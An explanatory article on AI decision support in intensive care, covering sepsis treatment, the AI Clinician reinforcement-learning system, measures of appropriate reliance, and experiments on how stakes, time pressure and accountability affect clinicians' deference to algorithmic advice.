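# Pressure to follow algorithms in intensive care and the ethics of AI-assisted treatment decisions

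## Treatment decisions in intensive care and the algorithms that inform them

An intensive care unit treats patients whose lungs, heart, kidneys or other organs are failing, and keeps many of them alive with machines and continuous infusions of drugs. Few places in a hospital generate as much data. Since about 2018, researchers have published a fast-growing number of algorithms that turn this data into predictions or advice. Little of this work has reached routine practice, according to *Integration, challenges, and future of artificial intelligence in critical care medicine* (2026). Decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient. A doctor or nurse sees the software's output but still makes the decision and is responsible for it. Psychologists, lawyers and ethicists have studied why clinicians follow that output, sometimes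 against their own judgement, and when they should.

### A patient in septic shock

A hypothetical patient, a woman of 71, is in hospital with pneumonia. One night, her electronic record shows an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening failure of the organs caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. Her nurse checks her breathing and blood pressure and calls the doctor on duty, who has to decide whether the alert is right. The international panel of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) recommends giving antibiotics ideally within an hour if sepsis is probable. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, the panel allows up to three hours, with rapid investigation first. The doctor therefore has between a few minutes and a few hours to decide. A wrong decision could leave an infection untreated or give the patient strong antibiotics she does not need.

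By three in the morning she is in intensive care. She has received 2.1 litres of intravenous fluid, the 30 millilitres per kilogram that the panel suggests as a minimum for the first three hours, but her blood pressure is still too low. She is now in septic shock. *Evolution of Sepsis Management in the Emergency Department* (2026) defines this as a condition in which, despite adequate fluid, a patient needs vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) to keep a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg and has a blood lactate level above 2 mmol/L. Mortality frequently exceeds 40 per cent.

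The intensive care specialist must choose whether to give more fluid, more vasopressor, or both. At night, the specialist may decide by telephone, with a junior doctor at the bedside. Extra fluid may improve circulation or build up in the lungs. Extra vasopressor may restore blood pressure, but too much can reduce blood flow to the tissues. The nurse then adjusts the infusion from minute to minute within limits the doctor sets, and is usually the first to see whether the treatment works.

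Guidelines settle only part of this. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends norepinephrine as the first vasopressor and, for patients aged 65 or older, suggests an initial target of 60 to 65 mmHg for mean arterial pressure. After the first 30 mL/kg of fluid, the panel accepts either a liberal or a restrictive strategy and rates the evidence as low certainty. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent randomised trials that compared the two strategies after initial treatment and found no difference in mortality. Two good intensivists could therefore treat this woman differently without either being able to show that the other was wrong.

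On the sixth day the patient is still on a ventilator, her kidneys have failed and she cannot speak for herself. Ventilation and vasopressors are now life-sustaining treatment, meaning that she would probably die without them. Her daughter acts as her surrogate, the person who speaks for a patient who cannot decide, and discusses with the intensivist whether to continue. Countries differ on which of them makes the final decision. They have days to discuss this, whereas the dosing decision allowed only minutes, but withdrawing treatment is irreversible. The daughter also depends on the doctor for nearly everything she knows about the prognosis. In *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care*, Beil, Proft and colleagues (2019) describe the medical professional as a gatekeeper for information and therefore the guardian of the patient's autonomy.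 When doctor and surrogate disagree about the odds, Beil and colleagues propose a period of observation, because the patient's course over several days reduces the uncertainty.

### Scores, alerts, recommendations and chatbots

Software could inform each of these decisions in different ways. A risk score condenses a patient's condition into a number. The best-known is APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), which combines age, chronic illness and the worst measurements from the first day in the unit. Doctors can use it to estimate a patient's probability of dying in hospital. Units have used such scores for decades, largely to compare groups of patients. Machine-learning models rank patients somewhat better. Beil and colleagues cite a comparison in which these models reached an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.78 or less for conventional scores. The AUROC is the chance that a model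 assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

How much such a number can help the woman's daughter is disputed. Beil and colleagues argue that probabilities are "meaningless" for a single patient, and that a predicted mortality of 10 per cent does not objectively differ from one of 90 per cent. That seems too strong, since somebody who hears 90 per cent has far more reason to prepare for a death. But a narrower version of the point holds, because nobody can tell from a predicted mortality of 90 per cent whether this woman will be the one in ten who survives, or what burden she would accept for that chance.

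An alert interrupts a clinician when a patient's predicted risk reaches a threshold that someone has chosen. A lower threshold catches more patients but causes more false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Supported Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* (2026) explains that models such as the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside a widely used electronic record, present their output differently depending on the hospital. Some hospitals use a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, and others use a continuously updated indicator on a dashboard. Pop-ups are much harder to ignore, unless there are too many of them. Another system, Sepsis Watch, sends its output to a nurse from a rapid response team, who reviews it and calls for help if necessary. Nguyen and colleagues report an association between this arrangement and faster antibiotics.

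A treatment recommendation goes further than an alert because it specifies an action, such as giving a certain volume of fluid or dose of vasopressor. A chatbot based on a large language model instead replies in free text to whatever the doctor typed, so if the doctor leaves out a patient's kidney failure, the answer will probably leave it out too.

Scores and alerts are in routine use in 2026, but systems that recommend doses for sepsis remain experimental. Closed-loop ventilation, in which the ventilator adjusts its own settings and the clinician supervises, comes closest to an exception. *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals* (Theilen, Kramer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 510 staff, most of them in Europe, and found that 68.2 per cent had encountered closed-loop ventilation at least once, compared with 13.3 per cent for decision support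 systems. Only two respondents mentioned generative AI, but the survey took place in 2023, and informal use of chatbots has almost certainly grown a great deal since. Formal use is at an earlier stage. Yeh, Shih and colleagues (2026) published a multinational consensus, *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, only in May 2026.

### How the AI Clinician works

Much of the research on dosing advice concerns one system, the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. It uses reinforcement learning, a method for finding the action in each situation that brings the most reward in the long run. Programs of this type normally learn by experimenting, but the team could not let one experiment on patients, so they trained it on records of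 what doctors had done.

The records covered 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis to a Boston teaching hospital, and the team trained the program on four fifths of them. They divided each patient's record into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory values. A clustering algorithm sorted similar steps into 750 groups, and each group served as a "state" that a patient can be in. The team described treatment during a step by the total volume of fluid and the highest dose of vasopressor. They divided each quantity into five levels (none and four dose ranges), and the 25 combinations were the possible actions.

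By counting how often patients moved from one state to another after each action, the team estimated T(s′, s, a), the probability that a patient in state s who receives action a is in state s′ four hours later. A patient's survival brought a reward of +100 and a death a penalty of −100. The value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′, s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over all possible next states, R(s′) is the reward or penalty on reaching s′, and V(s′) is the value of being in s′ if the same policy continues from there. The factor γ, which the team set at 0.99, discounts later rewards slightly, so that a survival ten steps away (40 hours) still counts for about 90. The program starts from a random policy, computes these values, switches in each state to the action with the highest Q, and repeats the process until the policy stops changing. For the woman at three in the morning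 it would find the state closest to her measurements and display the best action for that state as a pair of doses.

As a safety measure, the team discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so the program can recommend only what doctors had done fairly often. They also excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to maximise survival. The AI Clinician therefore offers no guidance on the sixth day. Its goal also includes a value judgement, because it is rewarded only for survival, whatever the patient's condition.

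On average, the program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, doctors gave vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and the program's policy would have given them 30 per cent of the time. The team estimated the value of that policy at a median of 84.5 on the scale from −100 to +100, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. They made this estimate by reweighting the histories of past patients according to how closely their treatment resembled the program's policy. No patient was treated on the program's advice. Mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses matched the recommended ones, but those patients may also have been less ill in ways that the 48 variables do not capture.

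Komorowski and colleagues themselves called for prospective trials. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a 2023 study from the same research group, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues said a prospective evaluation was under way. Three years later, Nguyen and colleagues judged that most of the evidence on AI for individual fluid treatment, including reinforcement learning, was still retrospective and hypothesis-generating.

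### Agreement and reliance

For 58 per cent of the time, patients in the 2018 study received very nearly the vasopressor dose that the AI Clinician would have recommended. The program did not yet exist when they were treated, so this figure does not measure how often doctors follow its recommendations. Most of the agreement must have been on giving no vasopressors. Patients went without them 83 per cent of the time and the program would have withheld them 70 per cent of the time, so both doses were zero at least 53 per cent of the time.

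Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. A doctor who gives a wrong dose because the screen recommended it may be showing this bias, and so may a nurse who misses a patient's deterioration because no alert appeared. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm that is known to be more accurate. In a particular case, overreliance means following the algorithm when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the terms in the same way. Overreliance need not come from bias, because a careful doctor may follow a wrong recommendation when the evidence at the bedside also supports it.

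To measure reliance, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have each person answer, see the AI's advice, and answer again. They compute two fractions from the results:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

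Suppose that doctors A and B both judge whether each of the same 20 patients has a bacterial infection, and later tests show which patients do. The doctors happen to give the same first answers.

| First answer | AI's answer | Cases | A ends with the AI's answer | B ends with the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 | 3 | 1 |
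| Right | Wrong | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| **All cases** | | **20** | **16** | **16** |

Both doctors end up agreeing with the AI in 16 of 20 cases, or 80 per cent. But A switched to the AI's answer in three of the four cases where switching was right, so A's RAIR is 3/4 = 0.75, and kept the original answer in three of the four where switching would have been wrong, so A's RSR is also 0.75. For B both figures are 1/4 = 0.25. A finishes with 10 + 3 + 3 = 16 correct answers and B with 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. The AI alone was right 14 times, as was each doctor before seeing its advice, so the advice improved A's score and lowered B's.

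The eight disagreements alone do not distinguish the two doctors. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) includes a "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the AI's answer, which is 4/8 for both. A doctor who never saw the AI's answers would still agree with it in 12 of the 20 cases. A doctor who always followed the AI would agree in all 20, with a RAIR of 1, an RSR of 0 and 14 correct answers, the same number as the AI.

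RAIR and RSR leave out the 12 cases in which doctor and AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the AI or on their own judgment. An older classification, described in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), counts the two cases where both were wrong and the doctor stayed wrong as overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues reply that it matters, above all ethically, whether AI advice led someone into an error or only confirmed one. Still, false confirmation can do harm in an intensive care unit, for example if it stops a doctor who has doubts from waking a colleague, and neither fraction would include that harm.

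A score of 1 on both measures is not a realistic aim. If an algorithm's errors follow no pattern, doctors cannot pick them out. Schemmer and colleagues point out that the best policy is then to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the doctor or the algorithm. Judging case by case helps only when doctors can recognise the algorithm's errors.

Calculating both fractions also requires knowing the right answer. For a suspected infection, doctors usually know it once the cultures are back. There is no such answer for a vasopressor dose, so Nagendran and colleagues measured how far a recommendation shifted doctors' prescriptions, which doesn't show whether the shift was an improvement. The decision on the sixth day is even harder to assess, because if the doctors withdraw treatment and the woman dies, nobody will find out whether she would have lived with continued treatment.

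## Whether higher stakes make people defer to algorithms

In a laboratory, unlike at a patient's bedside, experimenters can invent the case and set the right answer in advance. They can also make an algorithm wrong on purpose, and raise or lower the stakes without changing the rest of the task. Only a few experimenters have varied the stakes this way, and their results conflict.

### Reasons to expect more deference, or less

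Suppose the specialist treating the woman in septic shock wants to give more fluid, but the software recommends more vasopressor. If the specialist follows the software and the woman dies, the specialist won't feel solely to blame. Decision support may weaken a user's sense of moral agency and responsibility, according to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. Sharing the blame becomes more attractive as the possible outcome gets worse. A doctor may also expect to regret a death more after overruling the advice than after following it. And someone who thinks hard about a grave decision may realise how uncertain their own judgement was.

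The historian Theodore Porter offered a more political reason in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He argued that professions with secure authority prefer to rely on trained judgement, and turn to quantification when suspicious outsiders can attack them. A calculation looks impersonal, which makes it easier to defend than an expert's opinion. One of Porter's main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed cost-benefit analysis while rival agencies and other opponents were contesting its dams and waterways. An intensivist who has to answer to a family and a mortality review is similarly exposed, and can cite a predicted mortality of 90 per cent more easily than a clinical impression. But Porter was explaining how institutions changed over decades, which doesn't show that an individual doctor will defer to an algorithm.

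In *Do the Right Thing*, staff made predictions with the help of research data. Those in research and account services gave the data more weight when they were accountable for their predictions, while those in creative departments gave it less. Accountability also made people more confident, whether or not they were accurate. Perhaps people under scrutiny lean on the kind of evidence their colleagues respect. If so, relying on a number protects a doctor only when the people judging the decision trust numbers. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla see reasons why scrutiny could make managers rely on algorithms either more or less. Those who judge a manager may value an algorithm's objectivity, but closer scrutiny may also draw attention to its errors, which people tend to forgive less readily than human ones.

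That last point is a reason to expect less deference. If people want a human in charge when the stakes are high, they will reject good and bad advice alike, so RSR will rise and RAIR will fall. A more hopeful prediction is that high stakes will make people think harder and catch more of the algorithm's mistakes, so both measures will rise.

Higher stakes alone give a doctor no reason to switch to the software's recommendation. When the software disagrees with a doctor's choice between two treatments, the doctor's choice still has some probability p of being right. If a mistake in either direction does harm L, the expected harm is (1 − p)L from keeping the choice and pL from switching. The doctor should therefore switch when p is below one half, however large L is. Higher stakes justify more effort to estimate p, and they matter to the choice if one mistake is worse than the other. If people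 defer more when stakes are higher, with the same information and equally bad mistakes, the explanation has to be psychological.

### Raising the stakes in the laboratory

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) invented a bone disease and the creatures that suffer from it. The 52 participants were recruited through an online platform and were not medical experts. They looked at pictures of figures made of eight blocks and diagnosed the disease if they saw at least two symptoms. They judged 40 pictures alone, then the same 40 in a different order with an AI's diagnosis, which was right for 28 pictures and wrong for 12. One group of 28 participants read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and that they could lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90 per cent. The other 24 read that the disease was mild and that they could lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy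 fell below 75 per cent.

The raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis when the AI was present, but was no more accurate. It made significantly more mistakes than the low-stakes group on the pictures that the AI got wrong, though that measure includes pictures that a participant would have misjudged anyway. RSR excludes those pictures, and its median was 0.42 at low stakes and 0.33 at raised stakes. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty). Median RAIR was 0.61 at low stakes and 0.67 at raised stakes, a difference that chance could easily produce. The results are therefore only weak evidence that higher stakes made people defer more to wrong advice.

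These results are also odd, because the people with most to lose by copying the AI seem to have copied it more. A participant who copied it throughout would have scored 70 per cent, too low for the raised-stakes bonus, which was scaled down only as far as 75 per cent. Participants could have seen the AI's accuracy in the practice round, which showed the correct answers and in which the AI was also right 70 per cent of the time.

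In Johnson's study, decision time under raised stakes was practically unrelated to whether participants resisted wrong advice. In the low-stakes group, each additional standard deviation of decision time multiplied the odds of resisting wrong advice by 3.09. Raised stakes multiplied that effect by 0.32, which reduced it to about 0.99 (3.09 × 0.32). Johnson concludes that participants under raised stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. Johnson also did not control how long people took, so they may simply have taken longer on harder pictures.

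It is also unclear how much the stakes differed in the participants' minds. Both groups gave the task a median importance rating of 5 out of 5. The bonus and its stricter threshold may have influenced them more than the story about a deadly disease.

Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, found a shift in the other direction, away from the algorithm when stakes were higher. They asked 150 students to imagine managing a large company that needed outside advice. Each student chose between a consultant, who succeeded in 60 of 100 decisions, and a computer program, which succeeded in 70. Students received €1 if the decision succeeded, so the program was the better choice for everyone. Thirteen of 75 students (17 per cent) chose the consultant when the decision hardly mattered to the company, compared with 23 of 75 (31 per cent)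 when failure threatened the company's existence (p = 0.056).

Filiz and colleagues draw further support from the 99 business students, among whom the share rose from 12 to 36 per cent (p = 0.008). Subtracting them leaves 51 students from other faculties, among whom the share fell from 7 of 23 (30 per cent) to 6 of 28 (21 per cent). These numbers are too small to establish an opposite effect, but the overall difference comes entirely from the business students. These students may have known the situation better, as Filiz and colleagues suggest. They may also have learned that a respected consultant is easier to defend to a board than a program, which would be Porter's argument applied to a human expert instead of a number. The stakes were also hypothetical, since every student stood to gain the same euro.

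The experiment was a corrected version of an earlier one. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) gave 143 students the same odds of 60 and 70 per cent in one of six settings. In the high-stakes settings (driving, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal files), 49 per cent chose the human, compared with 29 per cent in the low-stakes settings (matchmaking, recipes and weather forecasts; p = 0.014). The team had hypothesised that graver consequences would make people more sensible about the odds, but found the opposite.

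But reading a scan differs from choosing a recipe in more than gravity. As the team itself notes, the tasks also differ in complexity, subjectivity, moral aspects, familiarity and the maturity of the technology. Weather forecasting, for example, has long been automated, while driving largely has not. The students' ratings of gravity did not differ sharply either, at 7.9 for the recipes and 8.7 for the criminal files on a scale from 0 to 10. Earlier studies had also disagreed, and one that varied the harm done by an algorithm's error found no effect on aversion. The 2026 experiment, which removed most of these confounds, had a weaker result.

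### Life-and-death decisions without a comparison

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much higher rates of deference. Across two experiments, 558 participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians, then saw one image again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

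When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online. The robot's advice was random, but participants received no feedback that could have shown them this.

Mistakes mattered in every version of Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, so the experiments cannot show that the stakes caused the deference. An older experiment suggests that people can defer this often without grave stakes. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had students do a simulated flight task as part of a course requirement, half of them with a monitoring aid that was occasionally wrong. Although the students knew that their gauges were always accurate, those with the aid followed it against the gauges in 3.9 of 6 cases on average, or about 65 per cent.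 No real or imaginary lives depended on their answers, though the two studies' tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

In the drone experiments, participants were less willing to defer to the robot when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies. Deferring after identifying civilians meant treating them as targets, so people resisted the robot more when a wrong reversal could kill civilians. This fits the calculation above, in which stakes matter if one mistake is worse than the other.

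In grave decisions, people may defer to a human adviser about as much as to a machine. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, asked 62 US military cadets to choose between sacrificing soldiers and sacrificing civilians, after the cadets had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. Advice to minimise total deaths changed the answers of 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot (49%) and 10 of the 21 with a human (48%). Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the opposite advice. This experiment also lacked a low-stakes version.

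### Money and the willingness to say "I don't know"

A doctor can often postpone a decision, for instance by repeating a test, waking a colleague or, on the sixth day, observing the woman a little longer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied a simple version of this choice. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without access to the AI declined 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people with access.

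Three of the experiments also varied the stakes. Half of the participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. When the team reminded people of this at every question, those who could consult the AI did so less often (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3) and declined to answer more often (8 per cent instead of 2). In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Among people who saw that answer, having money at stake still raised the share of correct answers from 7 to 14 per cent. People without the AI were right 27 per cent of the time, with or without money at stake.

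Higher stakes therefore made people follow a wrong answer less, even one they had not asked for. Most of the problem remained, since people who had money at stake and saw an AI answer were still right only half as often as people with no AI. However, ten cents is a small sum, and a hospital would not buy an AI that is nearly always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether an AI that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

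Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a larger improvement using reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot that they had secretly set to be right on some questions and wrong on others. One group received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was correct. In that group, people who consulted the chatbot overrode its wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, 92 per cent of the time instead of 88. These results would fit the idea that higher stakes make people think harder, but Shaw and Nave combined the money with feedback, which let people see when the chatbot had misled them. A doctor who prescribes a vasopressor rarely gets such clear feedback.

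### Time pressure and difficulty

High-stakes decisions in intensive care are often also urgent and difficult, so a doctor who defers to an algorithm in an emergency may be responding to time pressure rather than the stakes. Experiments on time pressure are no more consistent than those on stakes. Shaw and Nave ran another experiment in which some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit made people worse at the puzzles, but those who used the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72 per cent of the time) as without it (75 per cent).

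Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested medical experts. They asked 28 people who worked in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images belonged to a tumour. Two weeks later the same people repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. To measure reliance, the team compared the first estimate I, the AI's estimate A and the final estimate F:

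reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

Reliance is scored from 0, for an expert who ignores the AI, to 1, for one who adopts its estimate. An expert who first estimated 20 per cent, saw the AI's estimate of 40 per cent and settled on 30 per cent scores 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a modest but statistically significant rise (p = 0.017).

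Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often an expert started on the correct side of a clinically important threshold, 25 per cent tumour cells, and ended on the wrong side along with the AI. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7 per cent each. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. The team infer that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. With only 19 cases in each condition and wide variation among them, the difference in severity could easily be chance.

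The 7 per cent is a share of all assessments. Such an error was possible only when the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the rate among those assessments was much higher. But the 7 per cent may overstate the AI's effect, because nobody repeated the task without the AI and some experts might have crossed the threshold on a second look anyway. Rosbach and colleagues also cite two studies from outside pathology, one in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less.

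Difficulty has a clearer effect. In the first drone experiment, participants who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence in it at 66 out of 100 on average, while those who changed their answer had rated theirs at 49. The second experiment produced nearly the same figures. Among the pathology experts, those with more years of experience relied on the AI less. None of this is necessarily a bias, because people who are unsure have good reason to give advice more weight. But it makes observations from real intensive care units hard to interpret. Doctors are often least certain about the patients in the greatest danger, so they could defer more in the gravest cases because of uncertainty alone. To separate the effects of stakes and difficulty, an experimenter has to present equally difficult cases at different stakes, as Johnson did by showing both groups the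 same pictures.

### Accountability

High stakes don't always come with accountability, and people often have to explain decisions that matter little. Psychologists studied accountability early on as a possible cure for automation bias, mostly with pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights with automated aids that sometimes failed. Telling pilots they would be accountable did not significantly affect their performance, but pilots who reported feeling accountable checked the automation more, whatever the experimenters had told them.

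*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes the same link between felt accountability and checking in both students and commercial pilots, though the pilots may be the ones already discussed. The link doesn't show that feeling accountable caused either group to check more, because conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

External accountability appears more helpful in experiments with students. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared when the experimenters held students accountable. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in which accountability for accuracy reduced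 the errors people made by following a wrong recommendation. Professional pilots may have shown no such effect because they already felt accountable for their flights, and intensivists probably resemble them in this.

The effect of accountability may depend more on what people must justify than on whether they must justify anything. Students who must justify their accuracy have a reason to check the aid, but a doctor who must write an explanation only when rejecting a recommendation has a reason to accept it.

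### Choosing an algorithm and giving way to one

Johnson's results and those of Filiz and colleagues might not actually conflict. The students in Wolfsburg decided whether to hand a decision to an algorithm, and never saw what it recommended. Johnson's participants were shown a diagnosis whether they wanted it or not. Perhaps people avoid choosing an algorithm for a grave decision, yet yield when an algorithm's answer is already on the screen and contradicts their own. Both responses spare them responsibility, in the first case for choosing a machine and in the second for overruling it.

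| Experiment | How people met the algorithm | Effect of higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Filiz and colleagues (2023) | Chose it or a human, before any advice | Fewer chose the algorithm |
| Filiz and colleagues (2026) | Chose it or a human, before any advice | Fewer chose the algorithm (p = 0.056) |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, optional advice | Could ask for its answer | Asked less often |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, automatic advice | Saw its answer unasked | More correct answers, against its advice |
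| Shaw and Nave | Could ask for its answer | Overrode wrong answers more (with feedback) |
| Johnson | Saw its diagnosis unasked | More mistakes where it was wrong |

The first half of this idea holds up fairly well. In all three comparisons where experimenters recorded how often people chose or requested the algorithm, they did so less often when the stakes were higher. Only Johnson's results support the second half. In the closest parallel to Johnson's design, Marcoccia and colleagues gave people advice automatically, and higher stakes made them resist it. Johnson's participants probably did not notice that they were seeing the same pictures twice, so they may not have felt contradicted. People in the drone experiments gave way when they were openly contradicted, but those experiments had no low-stakes version, so their results fit almost any theory of how stakes affect deference.

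A better explanation may be that high stakes make people try harder, which helps only when effort can expose the error. Someone who works through a puzzle again can find the mistake in the chatbot's answer, but someone who looks longer at an ambiguous picture may only become less sure. Johnson suggests that such uncertainty, under pressure, led participants to defer to the AI. If so, high stakes would help a doctor to reject a false sepsis alert, which an examination and a few blood tests can often refute, but not a wrong vasopressor dose, which nothing at the bedside clearly contradicts. The film questions fit this explanation less well. In two of the three experiments with money, the money did not improve the memory of people without the AI, yet it helped people with the AI to reject its answers.

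None of these experiments included intensivists, and the only doctors among the participants estimated tumour cells under a countdown. In intensive care, whether doctors yield to an algorithm's recommendation matters more than whether they choose to consult it, because the hospital usually buys the software and alerts appear unasked. A direct test would give intensivists equally difficult simulated patients at two levels of danger, record a first decision, and then show half the doctors a recommendation while letting the other half decide whether to look at it.

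## What doctors do when the algorithm is wrong

Other researchers have tested doctors and nurses on clinical tasks without varying the stakes, and several deliberately gave them wrong advice. The results differed widely. Intensive care doctors in a simulated unit stopped most of the dangerous doses that an AI recommended, while doctors in an online experiment still believed that an ineffective drug worked after seeing 60 imaginary patients.

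### Doses in sepsis

Nagendran and colleagues showed 86 intensive care doctors, from juniors to consultants, 16 written cases of sepsis each on a computer. For each case, the doctor prescribed a rate of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. Some cases came with no advice, some showed what other doctors had prescribed, some showed the AI Clinician's doses, and some showed those doses with a simple explanation listing the measurements that had most influenced the AI's recommendation. Every doctor saw all four kinds of case, with different patients in each.

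Doctors who saw the AI's advice prescribed fluid rates that differed on average by 90 ml an hour from those of doctors who saw the same patients without advice. Their vasopressor doses differed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The differences were practically the same when the advice came with an explanation (85 ml and 0.05 micrograms). Seeing other doctors' prescriptions had a smaller effect, which chance could easily explain. These averages count differences in either direction, so they show that the advice affected prescriptions but not that every doctor moved towards it.

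Doctors' prescriptions became more alike when the advised dose was lower than what they usually gave, and more varied when it was higher. Perhaps doctors are more willing to give less of a drug than to give more, though larger doses also leave more room to vary.

Nagendran and colleagues planted no errors in that experiment, but members of the same research group did in a later one. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*) brought 38 intensive care doctors into a simulated unit at Imperial College London, with a mannequin they could examine, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, for 228 trials in all. The doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw an AI's recommendation on a screen, and prescribed again.

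The team had invented the recommendations. Four of each doctor's six were safe. The other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a steep rise in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves and blood pressure that was already high. After the second prescription, the team asked whether the doctor would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

Doctors stopped 83 per cent of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the 152 safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92 per cent for the unsafe ones, but that figure includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion without stopping the recommendation. Doctors did not stop about 13 of the unsafe recommendations, and in about six of those cases they did not ask for a senior opinion.

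Stopping a safe recommendation is not necessarily a mistake, because a doctor may prefer another dose that is just as safe, but it would make such a system much less useful. If one recommendation in 20 were unsafe, doctors who behaved like these would stop between six and seven safe recommendations for every unsafe one.

Doctors who rejected the advice could still be influenced by it. They changed at least one dose in 105 of the 228 trials (46 per cent). After unsafe advice, they shifted their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Much of that difference arose because the unsafe doses were further from what doctors had first prescribed. When Festor and colleagues measured each shift as a share of that distance, they found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. The doctors who moved most towards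 unsafe doses tended to ask for a second opinion, so a senior colleague might have caught many of these errors.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed 19 of the 38 doctors, whose glasses had recorded where they looked. Before these doctors saw any advice, their vasopressor doses differed from the group's average by only 0.04 micrograms, half the average shift after unsafe advice. They looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, compared with 704). Almost all of the extra looks went to the recommendation rather than the four explanations beside it, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

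The doctors also did not look back at the patient, the monitor or the chart significantly more often after unsafe advice. They probably recognised a dangerous dose by comparing it with the one they had just prescribed. That works for a gross overdose, but a doctor could easily miss a subtler error this way.

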